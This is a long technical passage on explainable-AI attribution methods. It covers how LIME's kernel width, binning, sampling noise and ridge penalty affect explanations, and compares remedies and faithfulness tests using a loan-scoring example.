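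Reducing the kernel width gives relatively more weight to samples whose other features resemble the applicant's, but it doesn't restrict the scored feature to nearby values. LIME records only whether a sample shares the applicant's bin, so an adjacent bin and the most distant one get the same weight. Even with the narrowest kernel, LIME compares an applicant in the second quartile of utilization equally with the first, third and fourth quartiles.

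Very small widths can also make all the coefficients zero. Gaudel et al. found this at a width of 0.1, when they explained one wine with three widths and got different explanations. The dataset has thirteen chemical measurements, so only about one random sample in 67 million falls in the same quartile bin as the wine on every measurement. At this width, a sample with even one measurement in another bin has a weight of about $10^{-22}$. LIME always includes the wine itself with a weight of 1, so it is practically the only point in the regression. A single point can't determine any slopes, so the ridge penalty, which favours small coefficients, sets them to zero.

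Garreau and von Luxburg say that the coefficients vanish as the width approaches zero, but this happens only with the ridge penalty. Without it, their formula gives an additive model the same coefficients at every width. The penalty can also matter at less extreme widths. In the loan example with a width of 0.25 and 5,000 samples, LIME's standard penalty would reduce the factor from 0.998 to about 0.24. At the default width, the same penalty changes the score by only about 0.2%.

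### LIME without bins

Users can also turn discretization off. LIME then draws each feature from a bell curve, converts the values to standard deviations from the mean, and fits the surrogate to these numbers. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) use this version because they believe binning loses information and doesn't generally make explanations easier to understand, even for a general audience.

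For the straight-line model of utilization, LIME without bins gives every applicant the same slope, 28.9 per standard deviation, so there is no jump at 50%. However, the slope doesn't show whether an applicant's utilization is high or low. Stadler and colleagues multiply each slope by the applicant's standardized value, which gives 2 for someone at 52% and 24 for someone at 74%. These scores are the differences from the average prediction of 50, and integrated gradients gives the same scores with the average as the baseline. Decile bins give fairly close scores, 5.6 and 27.8, while quartile bins give both applicants 16.7.

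An applicant who wants to know what would happen if their utilization fell slightly needs the slope. Bins, or the slope times the standardized value, are better for showing how their utilization compares with other people's.

Turning off the bins adds another setting, the centre of the samples. By default, LIME centres them on the average of the training data, but the user can centre them on the applicant instead. If the applicant's standardized value for a feature is $x_0$ and the samples are centred on the average, the weighted samples follow a bell curve with

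$$\text{centre} = \frac{x_0}{1+\nu^2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1+\nu^2}}$$

With sixteen columns, the default width is still 3. If LIME samples around the training average, the weighted samples for an applicant whose income is two standard deviations above average are centred only 0.2 standard deviations above it. The explanation then mostly describes how the model treats people with ordinary incomes. Stadler and colleagues say there are arguments for sampling around either the average or the applicant, but they prefer the applicant. This centres the samples on the applicant's income, but their standard deviation is 0.95 either way, so they spread almost as widely as the training data.

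*OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates the effect of kernel width with data from the curve $y = x\sin(x) + 10$ between 0 and 10. At $x = 4.7$, the curve is falling with a slope of −1.06, but it reaches its lowest point at about 4.9 and then rises steeply. If the weighted samples have a standard deviation of 1.5 around 4.7, the surrogate's slope is 0.39. Widening the neighbourhood can therefore reverse the explanation, from increasing $x$ lowers the prediction to increasing $x$ raises it. The documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

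Stadler and colleagues point out that a highly nonlinear model needs a narrower kernel and that a model can be more nonlinear in some regions than in others. A width that suits one applicant may therefore be wrong for another applicant to the same lender. In a simulation for *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), smaller widths more clearly recovered the dependence between features that the researchers had built into the data. A lender can't check a width this way because it doesn't know the true dependence in its own data.

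### Near a decision boundary

The output of a model that approves or refuses applicants is often nearly constant over large regions and changes quickly at the boundary between them. Explanations of predictions for applicants close to the boundary are therefore especially sensitive to the kernel width.

Suppose a model's output jumps from 0 to 1 when a feature passes a threshold. The table shows the exact slope per standard deviation that LIME returns when it uses no bins and centres its samples on the applicant.

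| Kernel width | Applicant at the threshold | Applicant one standard deviation below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

For the applicant at the threshold, the jump is always in the middle of the neighbourhood. A narrower kernel fits the same jump over a shorter distance, so the slope increases without limit as the kernel narrows. For the applicant one standard deviation away, a narrow neighbourhood doesn't reach the jump, and the score is almost zero. A wider kernel includes the jump but also more of the flat regions on both sides, so the score never exceeds about 0.24. As the width goes from 0.25 to 3, the score at the threshold falls by 1.22, about five times the change for the other applicant. In a model with a gradual transition, the score at the threshold would level off once the neighbourhood was narrower than the transition.

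With several features, a threshold also creates interactions. Suppose a lender gives 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for each of two features, depending on the quartile, and refuses anyone with at least 4 points. The total is additive, so the kernel width has no effect if LIME explains the total. But the width matters if LIME explains the refusal, because an extra point makes a difference only for people already close to 4. For someone with 2 points on each feature, just enough to be refused, LIME gives each feature an attribution of 0.67 with a very narrow kernel, 0.23 at the default width and 0.17 with a very wide one. If the lender's model produces a continuous score before applying the threshold, explaining that score instead of the decision can therefore make the width matter less.

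In this example, the kernel width also matters for people far from the boundary. For someone with no points on either feature, both scores are 0 with a very narrow kernel, −0.44 at the default width and −0.5 with a very wide kernel. Each feature has only four bins, and samples from the highest bins reach the refusal region even when the applicant is at the opposite end.

A narrower kernel can't help if the samples contain only one class, because when every sampled output is 0, every score is 0 at any width. Without bins, 5,000 samples centred on the applicant would include about seven beyond a threshold three standard deviations away, and usually none beyond a threshold four standard deviations away. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) therefore changes where the samples come from. Its method searches in a growing sphere around the applicant until it finds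 the closest point with a different decision, then draws samples around that point so that both classes are likely to appear.

This makes the scores more informative for applicants who want to know what separates them from approval, but the scores then describe the model's behaviour at the boundary, which may be far from the applicant. As with the decision-boundary baseline for integrated gradients, the closest point depends on the units of the features. If the lender recorded income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars and didn't standardize it, the closest boundary point could change, and the scores with it.

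## Sampling noise in LIME

LIME draws new artificial applicants every time it runs, so two runs with the same model, applicant and settings give different scores. How much the scores differ depends on how many samples LIME draws, how many of them have non-negligible weight, and how it chooses the features to report.

### Where the variation comes from

The random choice of bins and the random values inside them both add noise, in proportions that depend on the model. In the straight-line model of credit utilization, someone in the bin from 50% to 75% has a target score of 16.7 relative to the other three bins. With 100 samples, the score has a standard deviation of about 4. Less than a fifth of the variance comes from the values inside the bins, and the rest comes from how often LIME picks each of the other three bins.

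If the lender instead refuses everyone above 60%, the values inside the bins matter more. Samples at 55% and 65% are both in the applicant's bin, but the lender approves the first and refuses the second. The target is 0.27 and the standard deviation with 100 samples is 0.11. About three quarters of the variance now comes from the values LIME draws inside that bin.

Feature selection can make small differences look large, because a feature that narrowly misses the list disappears from the explanation altogether.

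Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME* (a different method from Gaudel et al.'s s-LIME), tested this on a breast cancer dataset. They ran LIME 100 times on a random forest's prediction for one case, with 1,000 samples and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed.

LIME can select features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing the one most correlated with what the earlier features leave unexplained. If two candidates are nearly tied, which one enters first depends on the random sample. That order affects what is left for later candidates to explain, so a near tie at an early step can alter the rest of the list.

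### How the error shrinks with more samples

In the toy credit-risk model, the targets are 2.34 for missed payments and 3.34 for credit lines. If we ignore the spread of values inside the bins, the score for missed payments has a standard deviation of 0.43 with 1,000 samples and 0.19 with 5,000. The two features appear in the wrong order in about 10% of runs with 1,000 samples and about 0.2% with 5,000.

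As with SHAP, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves that, for the image version of LIME, a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ is enough to guarantee an error below $\epsilon$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) finds the same dependence for a variant of LIME with continuous features. But these bounds are of little use for choosing a number of samples. The image bound contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width, and this factor is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width of 0.25.

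Computing time limits how many samples a user can draw. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, explained an image network's prediction for a photograph of a dog and found that a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 samples. Three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different parts of the picture. They also explained house price predictions 200 times each and measured the agreement between the feature rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Agreement was very low with fewer than 200 samples but rose quickly as they added more.

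### Narrow kernels and the ridge penalty

A narrow kernel gives most samples almost no weight. LIME's ridge regression minimizes the weighted squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. The strength of that penalty doesn't depend on the samples' total weight. If the total weight is too small, the regression can reduce its objective more by shrinking the coefficients than by fitting the model's predictions.

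The table shows this for a dataset with sixteen columns, using quartile bins and 5,000 samples. It assumes an additive model and leaves out the applicant's own record, which LIME adds with a weight of 1.

| Kernel width | Expected total weight of the samples | Share of each score that survives the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (documented default) | 2,580 | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | 375 | 98.7% |
| 1 | 19 | 81% |
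| 0.75 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | Less than 0.01% |

The documented default width grows with the number of columns, which avoids the problem. Fixing the width at 0.75, the value that Gaudel et al. give as the default, shrinks each score by about 90%. More samples would help, but at a width of 0.5 it would take more than 300 million for the total weight to reach 19.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability on images to this combination of small weights and a fixed penalty. Image LIME divides a picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels, and hides each one with a probability of one half. Tan and colleagues give a sample with $k$ hidden superpixels the weight

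$$\pi = e^{-k/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. With 20 superpixels and a width of 0.25, a typical sample with ten hidden has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a sample with only one hidden has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only one sample in 50,000 hides so few. The regression therefore has almost nothing to fit.

Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It hides each superpixel with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\sigma^2})$ and gives all samples equal weight. LIME and GLIME-Binomial approach the same scores as the number of samples grows, but GLIME-Binomial doesn't waste samples on pictures that would get almost no weight. Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples each method needs. The bound for LIME is exponentially larger, though LIME may need fewer samples than its bound.

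The GLIME paper tested LIME and GLIME on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each, and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from different runs. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's average Jaccard similarity was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, or about 11 shared superpixels out of 20. GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. Tests on film reviews with a language model showed the same pattern.

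Tan and colleagues also removed the weights and the penalty separately. At narrow widths, removing the weights made LIME more stable, but removing the penalty helped only slightly. This suggests that the two cause different problems. The penalty pushes the scores towards zero, but it doesn't change their order if it shrinks them all by the same factor. The order is unstable mainly because so few samples count, and removing the penalty doesn't change that.

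GLIME-Binomial's best results, at a width of 0.25, call for some caution. Its similarity rose from 0.952 with 128 samples to 0.998 with 1,024, but according to the formula, it hides a given superpixel at that width in only about one of every 9 million samples. For a photograph with 100 superpixels, about 99% of runs with 1,024 samples would contain only copies of the original. A regression on identical pictures can't separate the superpixels' effects, so the near-perfect agreement may come from the way the software orders ties. At a width of 0.5, where samples do hide superpixels, the similarity was only 0.596 to 0.772 for the same numbers of samples.

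The figures for LIME don't apply to its usual image settings either. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, but the default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe is cosine distance with the same width of 0.25. With cosine distance, their formula gives a picture with half its superpixels hidden a weight of about 0.5 instead of $10^{-70}$. The experiments therefore show what happens when the kernel is far too narrow for the chosen distance. A user can cause this by changing only one of the two settings.

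### Stability indices for features and coefficients

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures that a user can calculate by running LIME several times on one input. The variables stability index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. If $F_r$ is the set of $p$ features selected in run $r$, and there are $R$ runs,

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<s} \frac{|F_r \cap F_s|}{p}$$

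The VSI is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, usually expressed as a percentage. It needs to be compared with the value expected from random selection. If LIME picked 7 of 20 features at random in each run, the VSI would average 35%, and if it picked 10 of 16, the VSI would average 62.5%.

The coefficients stability index (CSI) measures how well the sizes of the scores agree across runs. For each feature, the software calculates a 95% confidence interval for the coefficient in every run that selects the feature. It then finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, and averages these shares over the features. A CSI of 100% means that all the intervals for each feature overlap.

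A high CSI is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. For example, one run might give a feature a score of 0.02 with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12, and another −0.05 with an interval from −0.15 to 0.05. The CSI counts these runs as agreeing because the intervals overlap, even though the sign has changed. Using fewer samples makes the scores vary more, but it also widens the intervals. If the intervals are accurate, those from two runs estimating the same value fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, whatever the number of samples. A low CSI therefore suggests that the intervals understate the variation between runs. This can easily happen because the interval formula assumes random errors of constant size, whereas LIME's errors come from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear one. The standard deviation of each score across runs is easier to interpret.

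Visani and colleagues tested the indices on loan data pooled from several Italian financial institutions. They trained a gradient boosting model (a type of tree ensemble) on 20 features and ran LIME ten times on its prediction for one good payer, with seven features per explanation. Under one combination of kernel width and ridge penalty, both indices were high, and the main reasons given for the prediction were the applicant's credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year. With poorly chosen values for these two settings, each run gave a different regression. The calculation took about ten seconds on a laptop, so rerunning LIME on a table of this size is practical. Visani and colleagues caution that even a stable LIME explanation may not approximate the model closely.

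### OptiLIME's trade-off

A wider kernel usually makes reruns more consistent, because more samples get substantial weight and they cover a wider range of feature values, which makes a slope easier to estimate. But a straight line usually fits a curved model less well over a wider range. *OptiLIME* measures both effects on its one-feature curve. As the kernel widens, the CSI tends to rise and $R^2$, the share of the model's variation that the surrogate accounts for, tends to fall.

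The OptiLIME procedure looks for the widest kernel that still gives an acceptable fit. The user first chooses a required value $\tilde R^2$, such as 0.9. The software then looks for the width that maximizes

$$l = \begin{cases} R^2 & \text{if } R^2 \le \tilde R^2 \\ 2\tilde R^2 - R^2 & \text{if } R^2 > \tilde R^2 \end{cases}$$

This function is highest where the fit exactly meets the requirement. It scores a fit of 0.95 no higher than one of 0.85, because a fit better than required means the kernel could have been wider and the explanation more stable. In the example, the software tries 20 random widths, then 40 more chosen by Bayesian optimization, a search method for noisy functions. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples, those 60 runs would take 300,000 model predictions for one applicant.

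The procedure assumes that $R^2$ falls steadily as the kernel widens. *OptiLIME* supports this with the theorem that a straight line approximates a smooth function better over shorter distances. But $R^2$ compares the error with the total variation in the neighbourhood, which also shrinks as the kernel narrows. At a local minimum of the function, the slope is zero and a straight line explains none of the variation, however narrow the kernel is. Close to the minimum, a line can explain 90% of the variation only if the kernel is very narrow.

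Stadler and colleagues applied the procedure to the same curve. It chose a kernel width of 0.285 at $x = 3$ but only 0.010 at $x = 5$, close to the curve's lowest point at about 4.9. At $x = 5$, the search for a stable explanation therefore ended with a very narrow kernel, the setting in which reruns vary most.

*OptiLIME* also recommends removing the ridge penalty. The penalty helps when data contain random errors, but a model always returns the same prediction for the same input, so its predictions contain none.

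Choosing 0.9 means judging how much local detail to give up, and the resulting kernel width differs between people. *OptiLIME* explains the predicted risk of death for two people in a US health survey. Ageing from 65 to 66 raised the first person's predicted risk by 3.56 points, and ageing from 49 to 50 raised the second person's by 0.79. The procedure set a slightly wider kernel for the first person, so part of the difference between the two increases could come from the kernel width rather than the model.

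### Remedies that reduce error and remedies that change the target

A remedy can make repeated runs of LIME agree either by estimating the same scores more accurately or by estimating different scores that vary less. The table compares the options, including DLIME, Zafar and Khan's deterministic version, which uses training data instead of random samples.

| Remedy | What it changes | Variation between runs | Target |
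|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | Number of samples | Lower | Same |
| S-LIME | Adds samples until the selection of features is stable | Lower | Same |
| GLIME-Binomial | Builds the kernel weights into the sampling | Lower when the kernel is narrow | Same |
| BayLIME | Mixes the scores with prior estimates | Lower if the prior is strong | Same, but the prior can bias any actual run |
| Wider kernel | Size of the neighbourhood | Usually lower | Different |
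| GLIME-Gauss | Draws samples from a bell curve around the input | Lower | Different |
| DLIME | Uses a cluster of training rows | None | Different |
| Green LIME | Places samples at calculated points | Lower | Different unless the model is linear nearby |

S-LIME is a stopping rule for the lasso. Whenever a new feature is about to enter, the software compares the two strongest candidates. It accepts the leader only if the gap between their correlations is large enough to make the same choice likely in a new sample of the same size. Otherwise, it calculates how many samples it needs:

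$$n' = n \left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the current number of samples, $Z_p$ is the observed gap in standard errors, and $Z_\alpha$ is the gap the test requires. If 1,000 samples give a gap of 0.5 standard errors and the test requires 1.645, the next attempt uses about 10,800 samples.

If two features matter equally, no number of samples will separate them reliably, so Zhou and colleagues suggest capping the number. Once the software reaches the cap, it returns the explanation without further tests, and the user should treat the order as unresolved. The test also applies to each step separately, so if five independent choices each have a 5% chance of changing in a new run, the chance that at least one will change is about 23%. The test covers only which features enter and in what order, so their scores can still be imprecise.

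BayLIME combines the new samples with a prior estimate, for example the average explanation for similar applicants. In the simplest case, with one standardized feature and equal sample weights $w$, the share of the result that comes from the prior is

$$\frac{\lambda/\alpha}{\lambda/\alpha + wn}$$

where $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior and $\alpha$ that of the new data. One of the settings that Zhao and colleagues tested has $\lambda/\alpha = 200$. With 200 samples of weight 1, the prior then accounts for half the score. If a narrower kernel reduces each weight to 0.1, it accounts for 91%. Ordinary LIME's ridge penalty works in the same way, except that its prior estimate is zero for every feature.

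The prior doesn't vary between runs, so it steadies the scores even if it is wrong. Its influence disappears as the number of samples grows, so the target stays the same, but users turn to BayLIME when they can draw only a few samples. If a lender used explanations of similar applicants as the prior, they would pull an unusual applicant's scores towards the typical ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". With an uninformative prior, BayLIME was no more consistent than LIME.

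They also tested BayLIME on traffic sign classifiers in which attackers had planted triggers (small patterns that cause a wrong answer), so the correct explanation was known. The prior came from a tool that tries to locate such triggers. BayLIME scored 0.406 and 0.637 on a measure of overlap with the true trigger for two kinds of attack, compared with 0.385 and 0.599 for LIME. A useful prior can therefore make the explanation more accurate as well as more consistent, although the gains here were small.

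DLIME avoids random sampling. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the method groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, uses nearest neighbours to find the cluster that suits the explained input, and fits a linear model to the rows in that cluster. Repeated runs therefore give identical explanations. But the linear model is now fitted to real people instead of weighted artificial applicants, so changes in the training data can change the explanation. Visani and colleagues warn that the fit can be poor where training data are sparse. If a cluster contains twelve people and the table has sixteen columns, the rows can't determine a separate effect for every feature, and comparing repeated runs won't reveal the problem because they will still agree.

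GLIME-Gauss draws samples from a bell curve centred on the explained input. For images, this means adding noise to the picture instead of hiding superpixels, so the attribution scores no longer depend on the colour that replaces a hidden patch. However, they now describe the network's response to small changes in the picture, not to missing parts. The similarity between runs was 0.86 to 0.92 in every reported test, from 128 to 1,024 samples and at all widths. Ten participants rated GLIME's explanations above LIME's (3.37 against 2.96 on a five-point scale for correct predictions), but they were judging how well the explanations matched their own intuition, not how well they matched the network.

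Green LIME, from 2025, places the samples where they are most informative about the regression slope. With one feature, this means two points at equal distances on either side of the explained input. The software adds slight random variation around these points to avoid evaluating the same input twice. If the model is linear nearby, Green LIME needs fewer samples than LIME without bins to estimate the same slope, but the two slopes can differ if the model is curved. For the curve $x^3$ at $x = 0$, LIME with samples centred there and a narrow kernel of width $\nu$ has a target slope of about $3\nu^2$, while two points at a distance of $2\nu$ give $4\nu^2$.

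Stadler and colleagues compared the methods at eleven points on the OptiLIME curve, with only ten samples per run and 100 runs per point. Green LIME had a lower average error at ten of the points, but at the right-hand end of the curve its error was about 35% higher than LIME's. The clearest benefit was at $x = 5$, where the average correlation between the surrogate and the model rose from 0.39 to 0.96. With one feature, the slope of a linear surrogate affects this correlation only through its sign, so the averages imply that LIME gave the slope the wrong sign in about 30% of runs there.

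This test used one smooth curve with one feature, so it provides little evidence about tables like German Credit. The comparison also assumes a suitable kernel width, which Stadler and colleagues found using OptiLIME's repeated runs. They acknowledge that this search would be impractical when predictions take a lot of computation, the situation Green LIME is meant for.

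## Choosing settings when the true explanation is unknown

Researchers cannot check a run's scores against the correct explanation of a prediction, because that explanation is unknown. This is a minor problem for settings that affect only estimation error, because a long run of the same method shows roughly what a short run should have returned. But a longer run cannot show whether a baseline, a background dataset or a kernel width was a good choice. With a poor baseline, for example, it only gives a more exact comparison with that baseline. Researchers use several other criteria for these settings, most of which can rule out some bad choices but rarely leave only one good one.

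### Doubling the budget

The following procedure uses longer runs to check shorter ones.

1. Fix every setting that changes the target. If the background rows are a random sample standing in for the full training data, treat the number of rows as part of the budget instead.
2. Decide what has to be stable, for example the top three features and their signs, and how large a change in a score is acceptable.
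3. Explain the prediction five times with different seeds, then five more times with twice the budget.
4. Stop if all ten runs agree on the top three features and their signs, and the average scores at the two budgets differ by less than the acceptable amount. Otherwise, double the budget again and compare the two largest budgets.
5. If the order is still changing at the largest affordable budget, treat the features involved as tied.

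Two runs aren't enough to check the order of two features. If the features have equal exact scores, each run orders them at random, so two runs agree half the time, while ten runs all agree only once in 512 times. The repeated doubling is practical because the whole search takes less than twice the computation of its last stage.

If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget, the two averages typically differ by about 1.7 times the error that remains in the second one. A small difference is therefore good evidence that little error is left.

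In the toy credit-risk model, LIME puts missed payments and credit lines in the wrong order in about 10% of runs with 1,000 samples. If searches started at 1,000 samples, roughly half would end after one doubling, and nearly all would end with the correct order.

Integrated gradients uses no random seed, so one run at each step count is enough. The user should also check the completeness gap, because a narrow jump in the model's output can fall between the steps at both step counts.

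The long run must estimate the same quantity as the short one. For example, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked their fast networks against a separate long Kernel SHAP run for each of the eight value functions. If they had used a single marginal run as the reference for all eight, they would have counted differences between the value functions as errors.

Doubling the budget can rule out a budget that is too small, but it can't help with the choice between two baselines.

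### Faithfulness tests have their own baseline

A faithfulness test compares an attribution with the model's behaviour. In the deletion test, the software replaces the highest-scoring feature with some other value, then the two highest-scoring features, and so on, and records the prediction each time. Let $r$ be the record that supplies the replacement values, and let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after the top $k$ features have taken their values from $r$. The deletion score is

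$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A low score on the deletion test is good, because the prediction should fall quickly if the top features were the ones that raised it. The insertion test starts from $r$ and restores the input's own values in order of attribution score, so a high test score is good.

Both tests need a replacement record, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing a baseline. Suppose a lender explains the toy applicant's risk of 12 using integrated gradients with two baselines, then runs the deletion test on each explanation with two replacement records. The table shows the risk after the first feature is replaced. Once both are replaced, the order no longer affects the risk.

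| Baseline of the explanation | Feature ranked first | Risk when the test uses (1, 5) | Risk when the test uses (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | Missed payments | 6 | 18 |
| (3, 2) | Credit lines | 10 | 4 |

Each explanation scores best on the test that uses its own baseline. If the test replaces features with zero, the two explanations tie because the risk falls to 0 whichever feature is replaced first.

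Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this dependence in a real network. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The replacements included noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that kept only part of their original spectrum. The methods' ranking changed considerably with the replacement.

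They also proved that the problem occurs in linear models. If the test sets features to zero, integrated gradients and three other methods get the best possible deletion score. If it adds uniform random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best. The best methods differ because zeroing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while the effect of adding noise depends only on the weight. For example, if a model has weights of 3 and 1 and the input is (1, 6), setting each feature to zero in turn changes the output by 3 and 6, so the second feature matters more. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to each changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more.

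Published deletion scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) sets deleted pixels to zero, while *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) replaces them with random values between 0 and 1. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) compares several faithfulness measures under different replacement values and recommends reporting results for more than one replacement value.

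Insertion rankings changed much less than deletion rankings when Picard and colleagues tried 11 replacements, so the insertion test looks more dependable. But it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of its score comes from images far from anything in the training data. An explanation scores well mainly by making the image look normal again in a few steps. The deletion test starts from a real photograph and gets 80% of its score from images that are still fairly ordinary.

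A good replacement should remove information without producing an image unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested did both well, and filling the gap with plausible content generated by a model didn't solve the problem. Even images made up only of replacement values often led to confident predictions. The team proposes an artificial image that brings the output of the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but the replacement depends on the model, and an equivalent record for a loan model might not resemble any applicant.

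The output scale may create a similar bias. Kim and colleagues compared explanations of a network's predicted probability with explanations of the raw score from which the network calculates it. Explaining the raw score gave a lower, and therefore worse, DiffID (their combined insertion and deletion measure) for all nine combinations of dataset and network, by an average of 0.129. They attribute this to unstable gradients, but DiffID may also favour explanations of the probability because it tracks the network's confidence.

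Faithfulness tests are still useful for ruling out settings that score badly with every reasonable replacement. For example, if an explanation ranks a column that the model never uses above the credit lines, moving the credit lines ahead of that column improves the deletion score whether the replacement is (0, 0), (1, 5) or (3, 2). But when the best-scoring baseline depends on the replacement, the test is not a basis for choosing between baselines.

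### Retraining the model

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The researcher replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every image with average values and trains a new network on the altered images. If the pixels were important, the new network should be less accurate. Because the new network was trained on images containing the replacement values, a drop in accuracy is more likely to come from lost information than from unfamiliar inputs.

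Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. After they removed half the pixels according to their own method's scores, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than with any other method they tested.

However, retraining changes the model. Suppose a lender sends a letter to everyone who misses a payment and to no one else, and its model uses only missed payments. An explanation that gives all the credit to missed payments is correct. If the lender deletes that column and retrains, the new model can use the letters instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then score the correct explanation as if it had picked an irrelevant column.

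The new network can also learn from the shape of the deleted area. If the deleted pixels form the outline of a bird, the network can recognize the bird even though its colours are gone. Kim and colleagues therefore also used ROAD, a test designed to reduce this leakage. ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset, so a lender can't use it to check the explanation for a single applicant. It requires retraining the network for every setting and every share of deleted pixels.

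ROAR can rule out settings that consistently miss the information a model needs. But if several features carry the same information, it can't show which of them the original model used. It also can't determine whether to compare an applicant with the average person or with someone the lender approved.

### Tuning settings automatically

If a test scores each explanation, software can search for the settings with the best score. Goh and colleagues' algorithm chooses a noise level for each image this way, and OptiLIME chooses a kernel width. Such a search saves work, but a flawed test can lead it to choose poor settings.

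Suppose software tunes the baseline $(a, b)$ of integrated gradients for the toy applicant, using the deletion test with the replacement (1, 5). The best explanations rank missed payments first, which happens whenever $b > 3a$. The deletion test uses only the order of the features, so all these baselines get the same score, even though the attributions are very different:

| Baseline | Score for missed payments | Score for credit lines |
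|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 7 | 5 |
| (1, 5) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 6) | 12 | 0 |

The software would have to pick one arbitrarily. With (3, 2) as the replacement, it would reject all three and choose a baseline with $b < 3a$. Searching over many baselines therefore hides the user's choice of reference in the test rather than removing it.

A test can be more useful for tuning a setting that doesn't define the comparison. Kim and colleagues tried six values of the setting that controls how much the stages of their integration path overlap, and the results were generally stable between 0.3 and 0.5. On one dataset of pet photographs, DiffID fell from 0.521 at their default of 0.4 to 0.363 at 0.6, which is a good reason to avoid 0.6 there. However, 0.521 is also their method's score in the main comparison with other methods, so they seem to have judged the setting and the method on the same images.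 Tuning on one set of images and reporting results on another would be better, because a setting can do well by chance on the images used to choose it.

### What an average score hides

Researchers usually compare settings by their average accuracy over many inputs. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues tested whether anything can be inferred about individual explanations from such averages. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four image networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes to pixels. They changed one setting at a time in several attribution methods and compared the resulting heatmaps.

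The table shows their results for the ordinary ResNet-50. Heatmap similarity is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical heatmaps. Localization error measures how badly the heatmap locates the main object in the photograph. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across settings for each photograph, averaged over the photographs.

| Method and setting changed | Heatmap similarity | Deletion score | Localization error |
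|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.180 ± 0.028 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.72 | 0.206 ± 0.052 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad, number of noisy copies | 0.79 | 0.234 ± 0.045 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Sliding patch, 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.82 | 0.234 ± 0.089 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| Sliding patch, 52 to 54 pixels wide | 0.96 | 0.258 ± 0.017 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |

Meaningful Perturbation learns which parts of an image to blur in order to lower the prediction. The sliding patch method covers one square of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes.

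A new random seed changed LIME's heatmaps substantially, but a researcher who looked only at the average deletion score would hardly notice. If the changes are independent between photographs, a spread of 0.028 in each photograph's score becomes a spread of about 0.0007 in the average over 1,735 photographs. We should expect the average to be stable, since no seed is better than another in general.

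Bansal and colleagues state that average accuracy doesn't reflect sensitivity to settings. Their results support this for seeds but not for all settings. In LIME, changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. In Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of optimization steps moved it 74 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the blur radius moved it about 17 times as much.

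A test's average score across images can rule out a number of superpixels that gives poor results on most of them, though the result depends on what the test uses to replace removed parts of the image. The average can't show whether the heatmap for a particular image is reliable, or which setting to use when several do equally well on average but give different heatmaps.

### Planting known reasons

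Researchers can also build a case in which they know the reasons for a prediction, then check whether an attribution method finds them. They can plant the reasons in the data or in the model. Planting them in the data is riskier, because a trained model may not use the intended feature. For example, suppose only missed payments determine the labels, but a column recording reminder letters is almost identical to the missed-payments column. The model may learn to use the letters, and an explanation that correctly identified them as the reason would fail the test.

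Image researchers often use the outline of the main object as a substitute for the true explanation, as Bansal and colleagues did when measuring localization error. But if a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a heatmap that correctly highlights the water will score badly.

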